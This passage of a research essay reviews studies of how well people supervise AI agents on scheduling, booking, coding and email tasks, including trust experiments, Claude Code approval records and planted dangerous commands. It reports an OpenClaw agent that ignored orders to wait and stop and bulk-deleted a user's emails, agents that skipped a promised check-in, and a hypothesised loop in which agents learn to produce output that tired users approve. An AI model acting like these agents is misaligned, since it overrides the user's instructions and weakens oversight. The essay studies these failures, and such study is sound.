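Workers' preferences partly fit the distinction between logistics and judgement. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs. The workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted an AI system to do each task completely, and the average rating was above 3 for 46.1 per cent of tasks. When workers gave a rating of at least 3, their most common reason was "freeing up time for high-value work", which they chose 69 per cent of the time.

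Tax preparers gave scheduling appointments with clients a perfect 5.00, the highest rating on the list. The 20 least wanted tasks included assigning stories to individual writers, which editors rated at 1.80, and setting procedures or schedules for clerical staff and keeping track of their daily work, which secretaries rated at 1.67. All three tasks involve deciding who does what or when, but the two unpopular ones also involve directing other people's work.

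Other results don't fit. Ticket agents rated tracing lost baggage only 1.50, and contacting customers to confirm reservations or tell them about changed travel arrangements only 1.67, even though most of that work is logistics. Computer researchers gave 4.17 to approving, preparing and adjusting budgets, which requires plenty of trade-offs. Workers may be thinking more about how tedious a task is, or whether they like dealing with the customer, than about how much judgement it takes.

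The rankings of individual tasks are also uncertain. Shao and colleagues collected 7,016 ratings and discarded some, which left an average of no more than about eight per task. After allowing for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, only about 5 per cent of the remaining variation in ratings came from differences between tasks. People who do the same task evidently disagree a good deal about whether they want to give it up.

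In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) asked people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, how much AI involvement they would want in 100 tasks. The scale ran from 1, no AI assistance, to 4, full automation. "Scheduling an important business meeting with several co-workers" averaged 3, which means the AI leads and asks the person for suggestions or confirmation. Deciding whether to hire someone averaged 1.8. Respondents rated the social skills needed for scheduling at 3.6 out of 5, so they didn't regard it as purely mechanical. Only about five people rated each task in each version of the survey, so the exact scores mean little. A more reliable result is that, on average, respondents did not want full automation for any of the 100 tasks.

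Seven years later, with agents on the market, many people still wanted a say. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Each person rated nine of 45 possible uses of an agent. They were more willing to delegate communication and travel than health or professional tasks. In their written answers, many were happy for the agent to do much of the work if they kept some involvement, oversight or the final say. Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy.

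None of these surveys involved watching anyone use an agent. Someone who says she wants the final say may still approve every proposal without reading it. A worker who says she would happily delegate scheduling may be picturing an ordinary week, when five people share a free hour, and may feel differently about a week when they don't and someone has to give way.

### Can rules keep an agent to logistics?

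A sceptic could argue that putting things in order always takes judgement, so nobody can delegate logistics alone. Even reading a calendar means deciding whether a block labelled "focus time" counts as busy. Falcone and Castelfranchi partly agree, holding that delegating to an autonomous agent always leaves something open because the agent at least has to monitor and adapt its own actions.

But the manager can make many of the decisions herself beforehand. She might write, "If we have no shared hour, move my own one-to-ones, but not the ones with trainees, and nothing past Thursday. If that doesn't work, ask me." The agent still has to rank her appointments by importance, but the ranking is largely hers. If she shares the rule, her colleagues can argue with it, which they can't do with a preference she has never stated. The last sentence of the rule is important because it stops the agent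 from settling cases she didn't foresee.

This answer to the sceptic seems good enough for routine meetings. It is weaker when the agent needs judgement to tell whether a rule applies, a difficulty that Falcone and Castelfranchi also recognise. An agent can apply "decline meetings with more than 20 people and no agenda" by counting the invitations and looking for an agenda, but it has to form a view of her job to apply "decline meetings that don't need me". Both look like rules on the settings page, and the vaguer one is easier to write.

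Rules also go out of date. The ones a manager wrote for her agent in January may still apply in June, when her trainee no longer needs a weekly talk and someone whose one-to-ones the agent can move is thinking of leaving.

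## Do people catch a planning agent's mistakes in everyday tasks?

Rules cover only the cases their author foresaw. In other cases, the user has to notice that the agent is going wrong, either by reading its plan or by watching it work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both on everyday tasks. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies, and analysed the answers of 248 who passed every attention check.

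### Six errands and two chances to step in

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model. It first wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into a single action, such as booking a flight. Everything was simulated, so no money changed hands. Each participant went through six tasks in random order: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights to Amsterdam and back, and planning a week in Japan.

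He and colleagues divided participants into four groups of 60 to 64 people. One group could edit the agent's plan before it started, one could supervise its actions, one could do both and one could do neither. Editing the plan meant adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. People who supervised the agent approved each action, corrected it in words or replaced it with their own.

Most people used the controls. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 supervisors changed at least one action.

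### Trusting a plan that looks right

Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5 and counted trust as calibrated when a participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower. They asked a similar question about the agent's execution of the plan and scored the answer by whether the result was correct.

The table covers participants who could not edit plans. In each pair, the first figure is for those who did not supervise and the second is for those who did.

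| Task | What was wrong | Trusted the plan | Got a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Two transactions in one main step | 89% / 80% | 0% / 0% |
| Card payment | No step to look up the full card number | 79% / 89% | 78% / 72% |
| Television repair | A last step that the agent had no action for | 90% / 97% | 44% / 42% |
| Alarms | Nothing | 94% / 97% | 95% / 89% |
| Flights | Nothing | 87% / 84% | 98% / 91% |
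| Trip to Japan | Sound plan, but the agent usually chose the wrong route | 81% / 81% | 6% / 23% |

Between 79 and 97 per cent of participants trusted each of the three flawed plans, and they trusted the sound ones about as often. Among people who neither edited nor supervised, an average of 86 per cent trusted the flawed plans and 87 per cent trusted the sound ones. Their trust matched the plan's quality 51 per cent of the time, and trusting all six plans without reading them would have scored 50 per cent. He et al. think the plans were convincing because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task asked for. One participant who could edit the plans wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

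These figures make people look worse at judging plans than they were. People were asked about the outcome, but the researchers scored their answers against the quality of the plan. Trusting the card plan counted as a mistake, even though it was reasonable, because the agent completed that task correctly 78 per cent of the time without help. Trusting the trip plan counted as calibrated, although it led to a correct trip only 6 per cent of the time. The flaw in the currency plan was its format. It listed both transactions under one main step, but this agent could take only one action per main step. The tutorial explained the rule, but anyone who read the plan as ordinary English would have found nothing missing.

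The currency task is a cleaner test of whether people notice mistakes. When participants couldn't edit the plan, the result was always wrong, because the agent bought the euros but never made the second transaction, a sale of 5,000 dollars. The omission was missed by everyone who trusted the result, which was 52 per cent of the people who did not supervise and 56 per cent of those who did. Far more, 80 to 89 per cent, had trusted the plan, so seeing what the agent did seems to have alerted many people who had found nothing wrong with the plan. Still, about half the participants failed to notice that one of only two transactions was missing. Supervisors who noticed couldn't correct the mistake, because the system did not let them add a step once the agent had started.

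### Editing and supervising

Editing improved the currency plan, raising its average rating from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4, and 10 to 13 per cent of those who edited it got a correct result. But editing worsened the three plans that were already sound. On the alarm task, correct results fell from between 89 and 95 per cent to between 75 and 82 per cent. Overall, editing raised the share of correct results by about 12 percentage points on the currency task and lowered it by about 13 on the alarm task. Participants deleted steps 394 times and split them 126 times, although the currency plan needed a step to be split.

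The earlier rule for when a check is worth making left out the risk that users spoil something that was right. Let f be the chance of this, and suppose that it costs as much as an error by the agent. Checking then reduces the expected loss only if

p × d > (1 − p) × f

If an agent gets 2 per cent of plans wrong and a check catches 80 per cent of those errors, then even a check that takes no time is worthwhile only if users spoil fewer than about 1.6 per cent of the correct plans. Participants spoiled the alarm plan far more often than that. They were editing in an unfamiliar format, and people who glance over a calendar entry probably do less damage. But as agents improve, users who like to adjust plans will more often be changing one that was already correct, and so risk spoiling it.

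Supervision did not improve people's judgement of the results. Trust in the execution was calibrated 64 to 66 per cent of the time in all four groups. Supervising took more effort, and editing increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Editors were also less confident about the plans, and supervisors less confident about the execution. It would have been useful for people to doubt the incorrect results more, but they seem to have become more doubtful in general. People who had used automatic assistants more were slightly worse at telling correct results from incorrect ones, though the correlation was weak (−0.20).

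### The trip to Japan

Participants had to satisfy a request for a trip that left at 8 a.m. on 1 October and returned at 11 p.m. on 7 October. It had to include Tokyo Disneyland, the Senso-ji temple, Ginza, Mount Fuji, a cultural experience in Kyoto, Universal Studios in Osaka and the deer park in Nara, and the deer park visit had to be on 4 October. Hotels could cost no more than 10,000 yen a night.

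The plan was sound and included a step in which the agent would show the user the itineraries and ask her to choose one. But when the agent ran without supervision, it made the choice itself. It usually picked route 1, which did not match the request, instead of route 2, and then booked hotels for that route. Someone who had read and approved the plan would have had good reason to expect the agent to ask first.

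Supervisors could stop this because they saw the agent's choice of route before it acted. About 15 of the 64 people who supervised without editing got a correct trip, compared with 4 of the 63 who neither supervised nor edited. This was the only task in which supervision significantly increased the share of correct results, and more than three-quarters of supervised trips still went wrong. Some failed because the supervisor approved the wrong route, and others because the agent didn't produce a usable action, a problem that caused nearly half of the failures on sound plans across the experiment.

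Based on their answers about trust, 63 per cent of people who neither edited nor supervised had miscalibrated trust in the result. At most 6 percentage points of that can be people who distrusted a correct trip, so at least 57 per cent trusted a wrong one and missed the problem. Among people who supervised without editing, the same calculation gives at least 39 per cent.

The action users had to approve identified the choice only as "route-1". To see that the choice was wrong, users had to go back to the itineraries and compare them with a request containing 11 details. Checking a flight to Amsterdam was much easier, and the agent hardly ever got that wrong.

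Of the six tasks, planning the trip comes closest to requiring judgement, because participants choose between whole itineraries. But the researchers had decided in advance that route 2 was right, so participants only had to notice that route 1 didn't fit a list someone else had written. A real traveller has wishes she never wrote down, such as a quiet day after the flight, and may discover them only when she sees a proposed itinerary. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes people who asked an agent to buy toothpaste and thought to specify a brand only after watching what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that users' idea of a correct result often changed as the agent worked. Supervising an agent may therefore help people form preferences, an effect that an experiment with fixed answers can't detect.

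The flight task has a similar flaw. The request is for a flight to Amsterdam tomorrow morning and a return tomorrow night, but it also mentions an important meeting next Wednesday. Unless tomorrow is that Wednesday, a good human assistant would ask whether the dates were right. The researchers treated booking the requested flights as the correct result.

### What would change outside the experiment?

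GPT-3.5 was already an old model when the paper appeared, and agents in 2026 are much less likely to drop a transaction or pick the wrong route. The success rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to current products. People's trust in the plans may be a better one, since newer models write at least as convincingly. The earlier experiment with a single automation failure suggests that fewer errors would not necessarily make the remaining ones easier to catch.

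The participants also had little reason to check. Prolific paid them £8.10 an hour for the estimated time, plus a bonus of 5p for each high-quality plan and each correct result. At that rate, 5p is worth about 22 seconds of work. A participant who spent a minute comparing itineraries would have earned less than the hourly rate for that minute, even if she was certain to find and fix an error. Someone actually going to Japan would have far more to lose and would probably check the route more carefully.

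In other ways, checking was easier in the experiment than it is at work. Participants had no clients waiting or emails to answer, and the researchers repeatedly asked them whether they trusted the agent. Participants still missed many mistakes, much like the pilots who accepted a poor route from their software, so giving users more time to review may not help much.

### Newer agents

There does not seem to be a replication that uses a stronger booking, email or calendar agent and counts the mistakes people catch. The closest study is *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), in which 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, for five everyday tasks. These included emailing a professor and fitting three assignments, a club meeting, a work shift and exam preparation into a two-day schedule. After each task, the students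 rated the agent from 1 to 5 on matters such as trust and whether it should ask before acting.

The email task had the lowest trust (3.10) and the strongest demand for approval (4.65). The students were happier to let the agent plan the schedule. Pochampally and colleagues think people become wary when an action is irreversible and others can see it. That wariness is sensible, but it would not protect students from an agent's bad priorities. An agent that gives Tuesday evening to the club meeting instead of the exam has made a decision for the student in a task she was inclined to leave to it. The ratings measure how much people want to check the agent's work, which may differ from how well they check it.

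*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) gives the example of a calendar agent that asks before booking a 15-minute slot for language practice, then two days later adds entries without asking. In its human study, a single intervention of the wrong kind sharply reduced trust. Language models that stood in for users were more tolerant, so they are a poor substitute for people here. However, the calendar agent announced what it had done, so the participants' reaction doesn't show that they would have noticed an unannounced change.

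Two studies suggest why web agents' work remains difficult to check. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people use agents including Manus and ChatGPT Agent, both commercial products, for tasks such as booking a trip. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the result, which might by then be far from what they had wanted. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, reviewed the records of 96 web tasks by hand. The agents took about 12 steps per task, only three of which contained information a user would need to verify the answer. If an agent names the cheapest student flat in Detroit, for example, a user can't tell from the answer whether it searched the right city and applied the student filter.

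The most harmful errors may also be the hardest to notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) showed 73 experienced users descriptions of ways agents fail, and the users considered the failures they rated as more severe harder to notice. In the rule for checking, L would be high where d is low. These ratings are opinions, though, and people can't report the failures they missed. Direct evidence comes mainly from programming. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found the hidden defects much more often in some tasks than in others, but they were about equally confident on every task.

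### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

A second experiment gives a more favourable view of supervision. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines dark patterns, which are web page designs that manipulate users into choices they would not otherwise make. Examples include a pre-ticked box to share personal data and a page that makes optional registration look compulsory. The researchers built 16 mock shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern.

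Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's agent, Operator, on the other eight. Operator had done best of the six agents the researchers tested on the same sites. When supervising, participants watched a recording of Operator doing the task. They could pause the recording, approve by letting it continue, or skip the task if they disagreed with what Operator was doing.

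Tang and colleagues write that people fell for fewer tricks in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised an agent than when they worked alone. But in the avoidance rates they publish, supervisors did better in ten tasks, worse in two, and the same in four, where everyone avoided the trick. Averaged over all 16 tasks, people avoided the trick 72 per cent of the time alone and 85 per cent of the time as supervisors. One of the biggest gains was on the pre-ticked box, from 33 to 80 per cent. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition. By Fisher's exact test, a gap as large as the one on the pre-ticked box would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time, which is weak evidence when there are 16 comparisons.

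Supervisors also paid less attention to the rest of the page. They reported noticing nothing manipulative 66 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product Operator had selected. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one said. Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags but, after going back to the site, thought the bags might be too small and would have chosen differently. The researchers scored each task by whether people avoided the trick, not by whether the product suited them. A manager could make the same kind of mistake by approving the hotel her agent selected without seeing the one next to her client's office.

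Participants also had trouble following the agent. Eight described switching between its written plan and the live page, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice. One assumed that it had picked the cheapest product. Several wanted the agent to fill in the forms but let them choose between products, and one suggested that it offer its top three.

### Why did supervision help more on the manipulative websites?

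The two experiments used different baselines. He et al. compared a supervised agent with the same agent working alone, which shows what the person added. Tang et al. compared a person supervising an agent with a person working alone, so the improvement includes whatever the agent did well alone.

Much of the supervisors' success may have come from Operator itself. When the researchers tested it alone, it avoided 11 of the 16 tricks and stopped to ask the user on the other five. If the recordings went the same way, supervisors could have avoided those 11 tricks just by letting the video play. They avoided them 98 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for people working alone. On the five sites where Operator had handed the decision back to the user, supervisors avoided the trick only 54 per cent of the time, though this was still better than the 33 per cent for people working alone.

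The experiments also defined success differently. On a manipulative website, a supervisor could succeed by skipping the task, without identifying the trick or buying anything. Many skipped it when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. For the trip to Japan, a supervisor had to notice the wrong route, work out the right one and get the agent to book it. Many people who notice that something is wrong would fail at one of the other two steps.

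The experiment also had no penalty for skipping. At work, a manager who rejects her agent's hotel still needs somewhere to stay, and if she has a train to catch, she may accept a booking that she would have skipped in the experiment. Vague unease is more useful when she can safely do nothing, for example when an agent is about to accept an optional invitation or share her contact details. Most calendar and travel tasks are more like booking the hotel, because someone has to find an arrangement that works.

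## Does checking decline as people get used to an agent?

Both of those experiments measured people in a single sitting. A manager who hands her calendar to an agent in January will have seen it arrange hundreds of meetings by June, and may by then hardly check its work. The best records of how supervision changes with experience come from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people supervise Claude Code, the company's agent for writing, editing and running software. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

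### Approving less and interrupting more

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose. Anthropic counted them per turn, a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced people interrupted about 9 per cent.

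The first trend looks like growing complacency, as if users stop checking an agent once it has worked well for weeks, just as people stopped checking within half an hour in the 1993 monitoring experiment. Anthropic prefers another explanation, that users change how they supervise. They rarely need to interrupt while they are approving every action, but once they let the agent run, they have to watch for trouble and step in.

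Either explanation could be right, because the records don't show how often the agent went wrong or how many of its errors users missed. Suppose it goes wrong in 6 per cent of new users' turns and they stop it in 5 per cent, catching five errors in six. If experienced users give it harder jobs, it might go wrong in 18 per cent of their turns, and by interrupting 9 per cent they would catch only half the errors. But if it goes wrong in 10 per cent of turns for everyone, the same interruption rates mean that new users catch 50 per cent of errors and experienced users catch 90 per cent.

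Even this example overstates what the records can show, because it treats every interruption as a caught error. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. New users can also catch errors by refusing an action, which doesn't count as an interruption.

The change in how people supervise probably does not fully explain the rise in interruptions. If people interrupted at one fixed rate with auto-approve and another without it, and all sessions had about the same number of turns, the rates would have to be as far apart as 21 per cent with auto-approve and 1 per cent without it to produce the published averages. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

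The people with 750 sessions were also unusual. The auto-approve analysis covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published it in February had averaged about five a day. People who used the agent this often may have been more willing than most to auto-approve its actions from the start.

Anthropic's staff intervened less often between August and December 2025, going from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, so the doubling is uncertain. But if the agent did improve that much, its users were right to step in less.

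Watching an agent and stepping in when needed suits software development better than scheduling. As Anthropic points out, people can test and review software before they release it. Copilot moves a meeting in a single action, often while the user is doing something else, so she has no chance to interrupt. If she stops approving each move, she can only check the results afterwards.

Anthropic also examined agents that other firms had built on its models, including some that do office work. Claude rated the agents' actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Monitoring email and alerting people to urgent messages averaged 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. But the ratings cover only actions the agent took, not the urgent messages it never flagged.

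### Counting what people miss

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports how often testers blocked dangerous commands, a kind of count that the February records lack. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the real command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

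That decline is steep, but the starting point is more worrying. Testers approved about five in six dangerous commands before they had much time to get used to the prompts, so habit can explain only a small part of the failure. They were also working in a test environment, with no project of their own to lose.

The decline is open to doubt. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier all along. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was announcing an automatic check to replace the prompts, 97 per cent of which users approve. A fall within one session could be tiredness that passes overnight, so it doesn't show what happens over six months.

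A change to Anthropic's defaults makes it harder to find out whether people check less as they get used to an agent. From 14 August, new sessions on several of its plans skipped step-by-step approval unless the user had chosen another default, and in October the company said it would extend this to most Claude apps. Many people will now start with the automatic approval that experienced users in February had adopted over time, so a high rate of it will be weak evidence of how their trust developed.

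Some evidence covers a longer period, but it concerns chatbots and relies on self-reports. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports three surveys at one academic institute over about six months. By the third, all respondents used ChatGPT and 95.7 per cent used it daily. But 39.1 per cent described the same routine of first thinking about the problem, then searching the internet, then asking ChatGPT and working further on its answer. Heavy use hadn't stopped these people from thinking for themselves, if they described their habits accurately.

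### People who checked and still missed the defect

*Looks Fine to Me*, published in October 2026, illustrates why people's descriptions of their own checking are not very reliable. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it. Some had done so deliberately, because the task mattered little or they were in a hurry. Repeated success also led people to stop checking. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Others realised only afterwards that they hadn't evaluated the output, for instance when an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. The interviews would have missed any lapses that participants never discovered.

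In the experiment that followed, 36 people with at least basic skill in the programming language Python each did six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a defect that made the supplied tests fail in two others. In the last two, it had a silent error, which broke one of the requirements but passed the tests. The researchers had told everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

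Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. They left the other 43 in place, and in 34 of those cases (79 per cent) they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

The researchers traced what happened in each task.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
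| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 37 of the 43 failures, the participant had done more than the required minimum. Most had checked, but in a way that could not reveal the error. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Some general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example, would not necessarily expose this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. A user who runs the wrong check still spends the time and effort but has almost no chance of finding the error.

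Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though they presumably spent some of the extra time fixing it. Participants with more Python skill did better, with beginners fixing 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference.

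The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after they saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had done. They went beyond the required tests about equally often in both rounds (about 92 and 91 per cent of the time), but in the second their checks were more often aimed at the right problem and they understood the results better. One participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions", so some of the improvement may have come from knowing what kind of experiment it was.

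A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, which is too few to show that a single success is enough to restore trust. If participants had fixed one more, making it 2 of 11, a gap that large would arise by chance about 14 per cent of the time by Fisher's exact test.

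There is a further reason to doubt that a visible failure made people alert and that the effect then wore off. Participants fixed 39 per cent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, so they should have returned to about that level. They dropped to 9 per cent, which suggests that those six people were less careful or less lucky than the rest. Overall, detection was about the same before and after a visible failure.

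### From code to calendars

In a calendar, the equivalent of passing tests is that nothing overlaps and everyone has accepted. A manager who scans her week for clashes and finds none may feel she has checked it, but that scan won't show her a meeting that has moved past its deadline. So the gap between general and well-aimed checks probably applies to logistics too.

Programmers who knew Python well caught more problems. This may be encouraging for a manager, who usually knows her own job better than a beginner knows Python. A new employee who lets an agent arrange a week of meetings with strangers is in a weaker position, and years of using agents may not make up for that lack of knowledge.

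The detection rates don't apply directly to agents that handle logistics. Two-thirds of the agent's first attempts were faulty, and there were only six tasks, so nobody saw a long run of successes. The experiment therefore can't show how people check after months with an agent that is nearly always right. Checking a calendar also differs from checking code, because a user can't test a schedule in advance the way a programmer can run a function repeatedly. On the other hand, anyone can read a calendar entry and see, without training, that a hotel booking is for the wrong night.

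Of the results, the improvement between rounds seems least likely to recur at work, because participants learned within the session how well their solutions had done. A manager who misses a silent error has much less chance to learn which checks she should have made.

### Does supervising agents wear out the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an agent damages the abilities needed to supervise it. An agent produces more steps than anyone can follow and keeps asking for approval, so people tire and approve out of habit. They also lose touch with work they no longer do themselves, as Bainbridge warned of plant operators in 1983.

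Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop that industrial plants did not have, though they don't claim to have observed it. Developers often train AI systems on signals from users. If an approval counts as a success, an agent may learn to produce whatever a tired person will approve, such as a confident summary that is easy to skim. With a calendar agent, a vendor might count every rescheduled meeting that nobody moved back as a good decision, and so reward changes that nobody noticed.

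The paper is a position paper with no new experiment. It draws on research into automation, programmers' accounts of tedious reviewing, and early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Little of this evidence comes from following the same people as they supervise agents over time.

The argument combines a loss of attention with a loss of ability, but there is better evidence for the loss of attention. If Anthropic's testers did get worse at checking as they saw more prompts, they could have been tired or bored but still able to recognise a dangerous command. A loss of ability would be more serious, because a break wouldn't restore it.

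*Looks Fine to Me* offers a rough test of whether supervising agents erodes the ability to supervise them. Participants who often delegate to agents caught no fewer silent defects than those who rarely do. However, participants reported their own experience, and with only 36 of them a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate decline. The rise from 28 to 51 per cent is stronger evidence against the general claim, because those participants got better at supervising an agent after getting feedback on how they were doing. Perhaps supervising erodes this ability only when people never learn what they missed.

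Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way, which is much harder to keep track of. They also think that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first argument is convincing for an agent that works through an inbox overnight, but less so for one that moves a single meeting, because the user can judge the new time about as easily as a search result.

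Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether a user disagrees with the agent less often over time, or reviews its work faster while approving just as much. These signs have the same weakness as the Claude Code records, because a user also disagrees less with an agent that has improved. A better test, which they also suggest, is to plant known errors in the agent's output and record how many the user catches, in her first month and again in her sixth. A planted error might be a call scheduled at three in the morning for a colleague in Singapore, which the employer would have to correct before anyone acted on it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that a firm could use the results in performance reviews. That risk might be acceptable in a study with volunteers, but nobody seems to have published one for calendar or email agents.

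### An inbox agent that had worked for weeks

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, posted on X that an OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her email. Fortune reported the incident in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) and *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026). Everything known about the incident comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots.

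A Meta AI safety researcher tested the OpenClaw agent for weeks on a small inbox, where it suggested what to archive or delete and waited for her decision. She then asked it to do the same with her real inbox and to take no action until she told it to. That inbox was so large that the agent ran out of room for its record of the conversation and compressed it, and she says her instruction to wait was lost in the process. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes a message from the agent saying it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails".

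Yue was paying attention to the agent. The screenshots, described on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, show her asking it at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing and ordering it to stop in capital letters by 6:03. It carried on, and she had to run to the computer to shut it down. As a precaution, she had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

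Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident because the arrangement had worked for weeks. Her mistake was to treat success on a small inbox as evidence about a large one. A few weeks without an error were weak evidence even for the small inbox, for the same reason that spot checks of a single calendar are. They provided almost no evidence about the large inbox, because the agent had never had to compress the conversation when working on the small one. She also had more to lose with the large inbox, since it held emails she needed.

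Office workers can easily make the same assumption. An agent that arranged a quiet August perfectly hasn't shown that it can handle the last week of the financial year, when everyone is busy and meetings are tied to deadlines. If a manager has relaxed her checks over the summer, she should look closely again when the work changes, though the agent will give her no particular reason to. Yue was alerted by hundreds of disappearing emails. If the agent had archived only three important ones, she might still have thought the test was a success.

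## Is the attention that delegation frees spent on better judgement?

Yue's agent was supposed to save her the work of clearing an inbox. The usual argument for delegating logistics is that an agent saves time, people spend that time on decisions that matter, and those decisions improve. Any of these steps can fail. A manager who gets two hours back might fill them with more email, or spend them on the budget and reach the same conclusion she would have reached without them.

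### Fewer hours on email

The best evidence that an assistant saves time comes from an experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half got access to Copilot for six months. At the time, users could prompt it to summarise email threads, flag messages that needed a reply, draft answers and report what people had said in video meetings. Microsoft's software logged when people opened emails, attended meetings and edited documents, but did not record the content.

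The figures below are hours per week, except in the last row.

| Measure | Average before | Effect of having access | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Half-hour or longer blocks without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Video meetings | 5.2 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Working in Word | 1.6 | No clear change | No clear change |
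| Hours from start to finish of a document with several authors | 288 | −42 | −73 |

The third column includes everyone who was offered Copilot, even the 10 per cent who never opened it. The last column shows the estimated effect on people who used it in at least half of the weeks, assuming that they account for the whole difference between the two groups. If occasional users saved some time too, 3.6 hours is an overestimate. The safer figure is 1.3 hours, or 11 per cent of the time people had been spending on email.

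Even that figure depends on how Dillon and colleagues counted. They treated a person as working on email until she had gone 15 minutes without opening a new message, so someone who opened one every ten minutes while writing a budget was counted as "on email" all morning. If Copilot helped her deal with her messages in one go, her recorded email time would fall by much more than her reading time. A companion paper on the same experiment, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), reports that people who used Copilot spent only half an hour less per week reading email. But fewer interruptions may help someone making a decision more than a few minutes less reading would.

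Three of the four authors work for Microsoft, whose marketing team recruited the firms. Random assignment makes the comparison within those firms fair, but firms with less interest in Copilot might see smaller savings.

### Where did the time go?

The logs contain little evidence about whether regular users spent the freed attention on better judgement. These users replied to about as many email threads as before, attended meetings for about as long and finished about as many documents. Almost a quarter of the time they saved on email was outside working hours, so they may have spent some of it with their families or sleeping.

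The rest of the freed time is harder to trace. Dillon and colleagues call the longer blocks without email "concentration time", whether workers spend them weighing up a budget or reading the news. They conclude that workers did not take on new responsibilities. Workers may still have made better judgements by thinking harder about the same work, but the experiment didn't measure the quality of their decisions.

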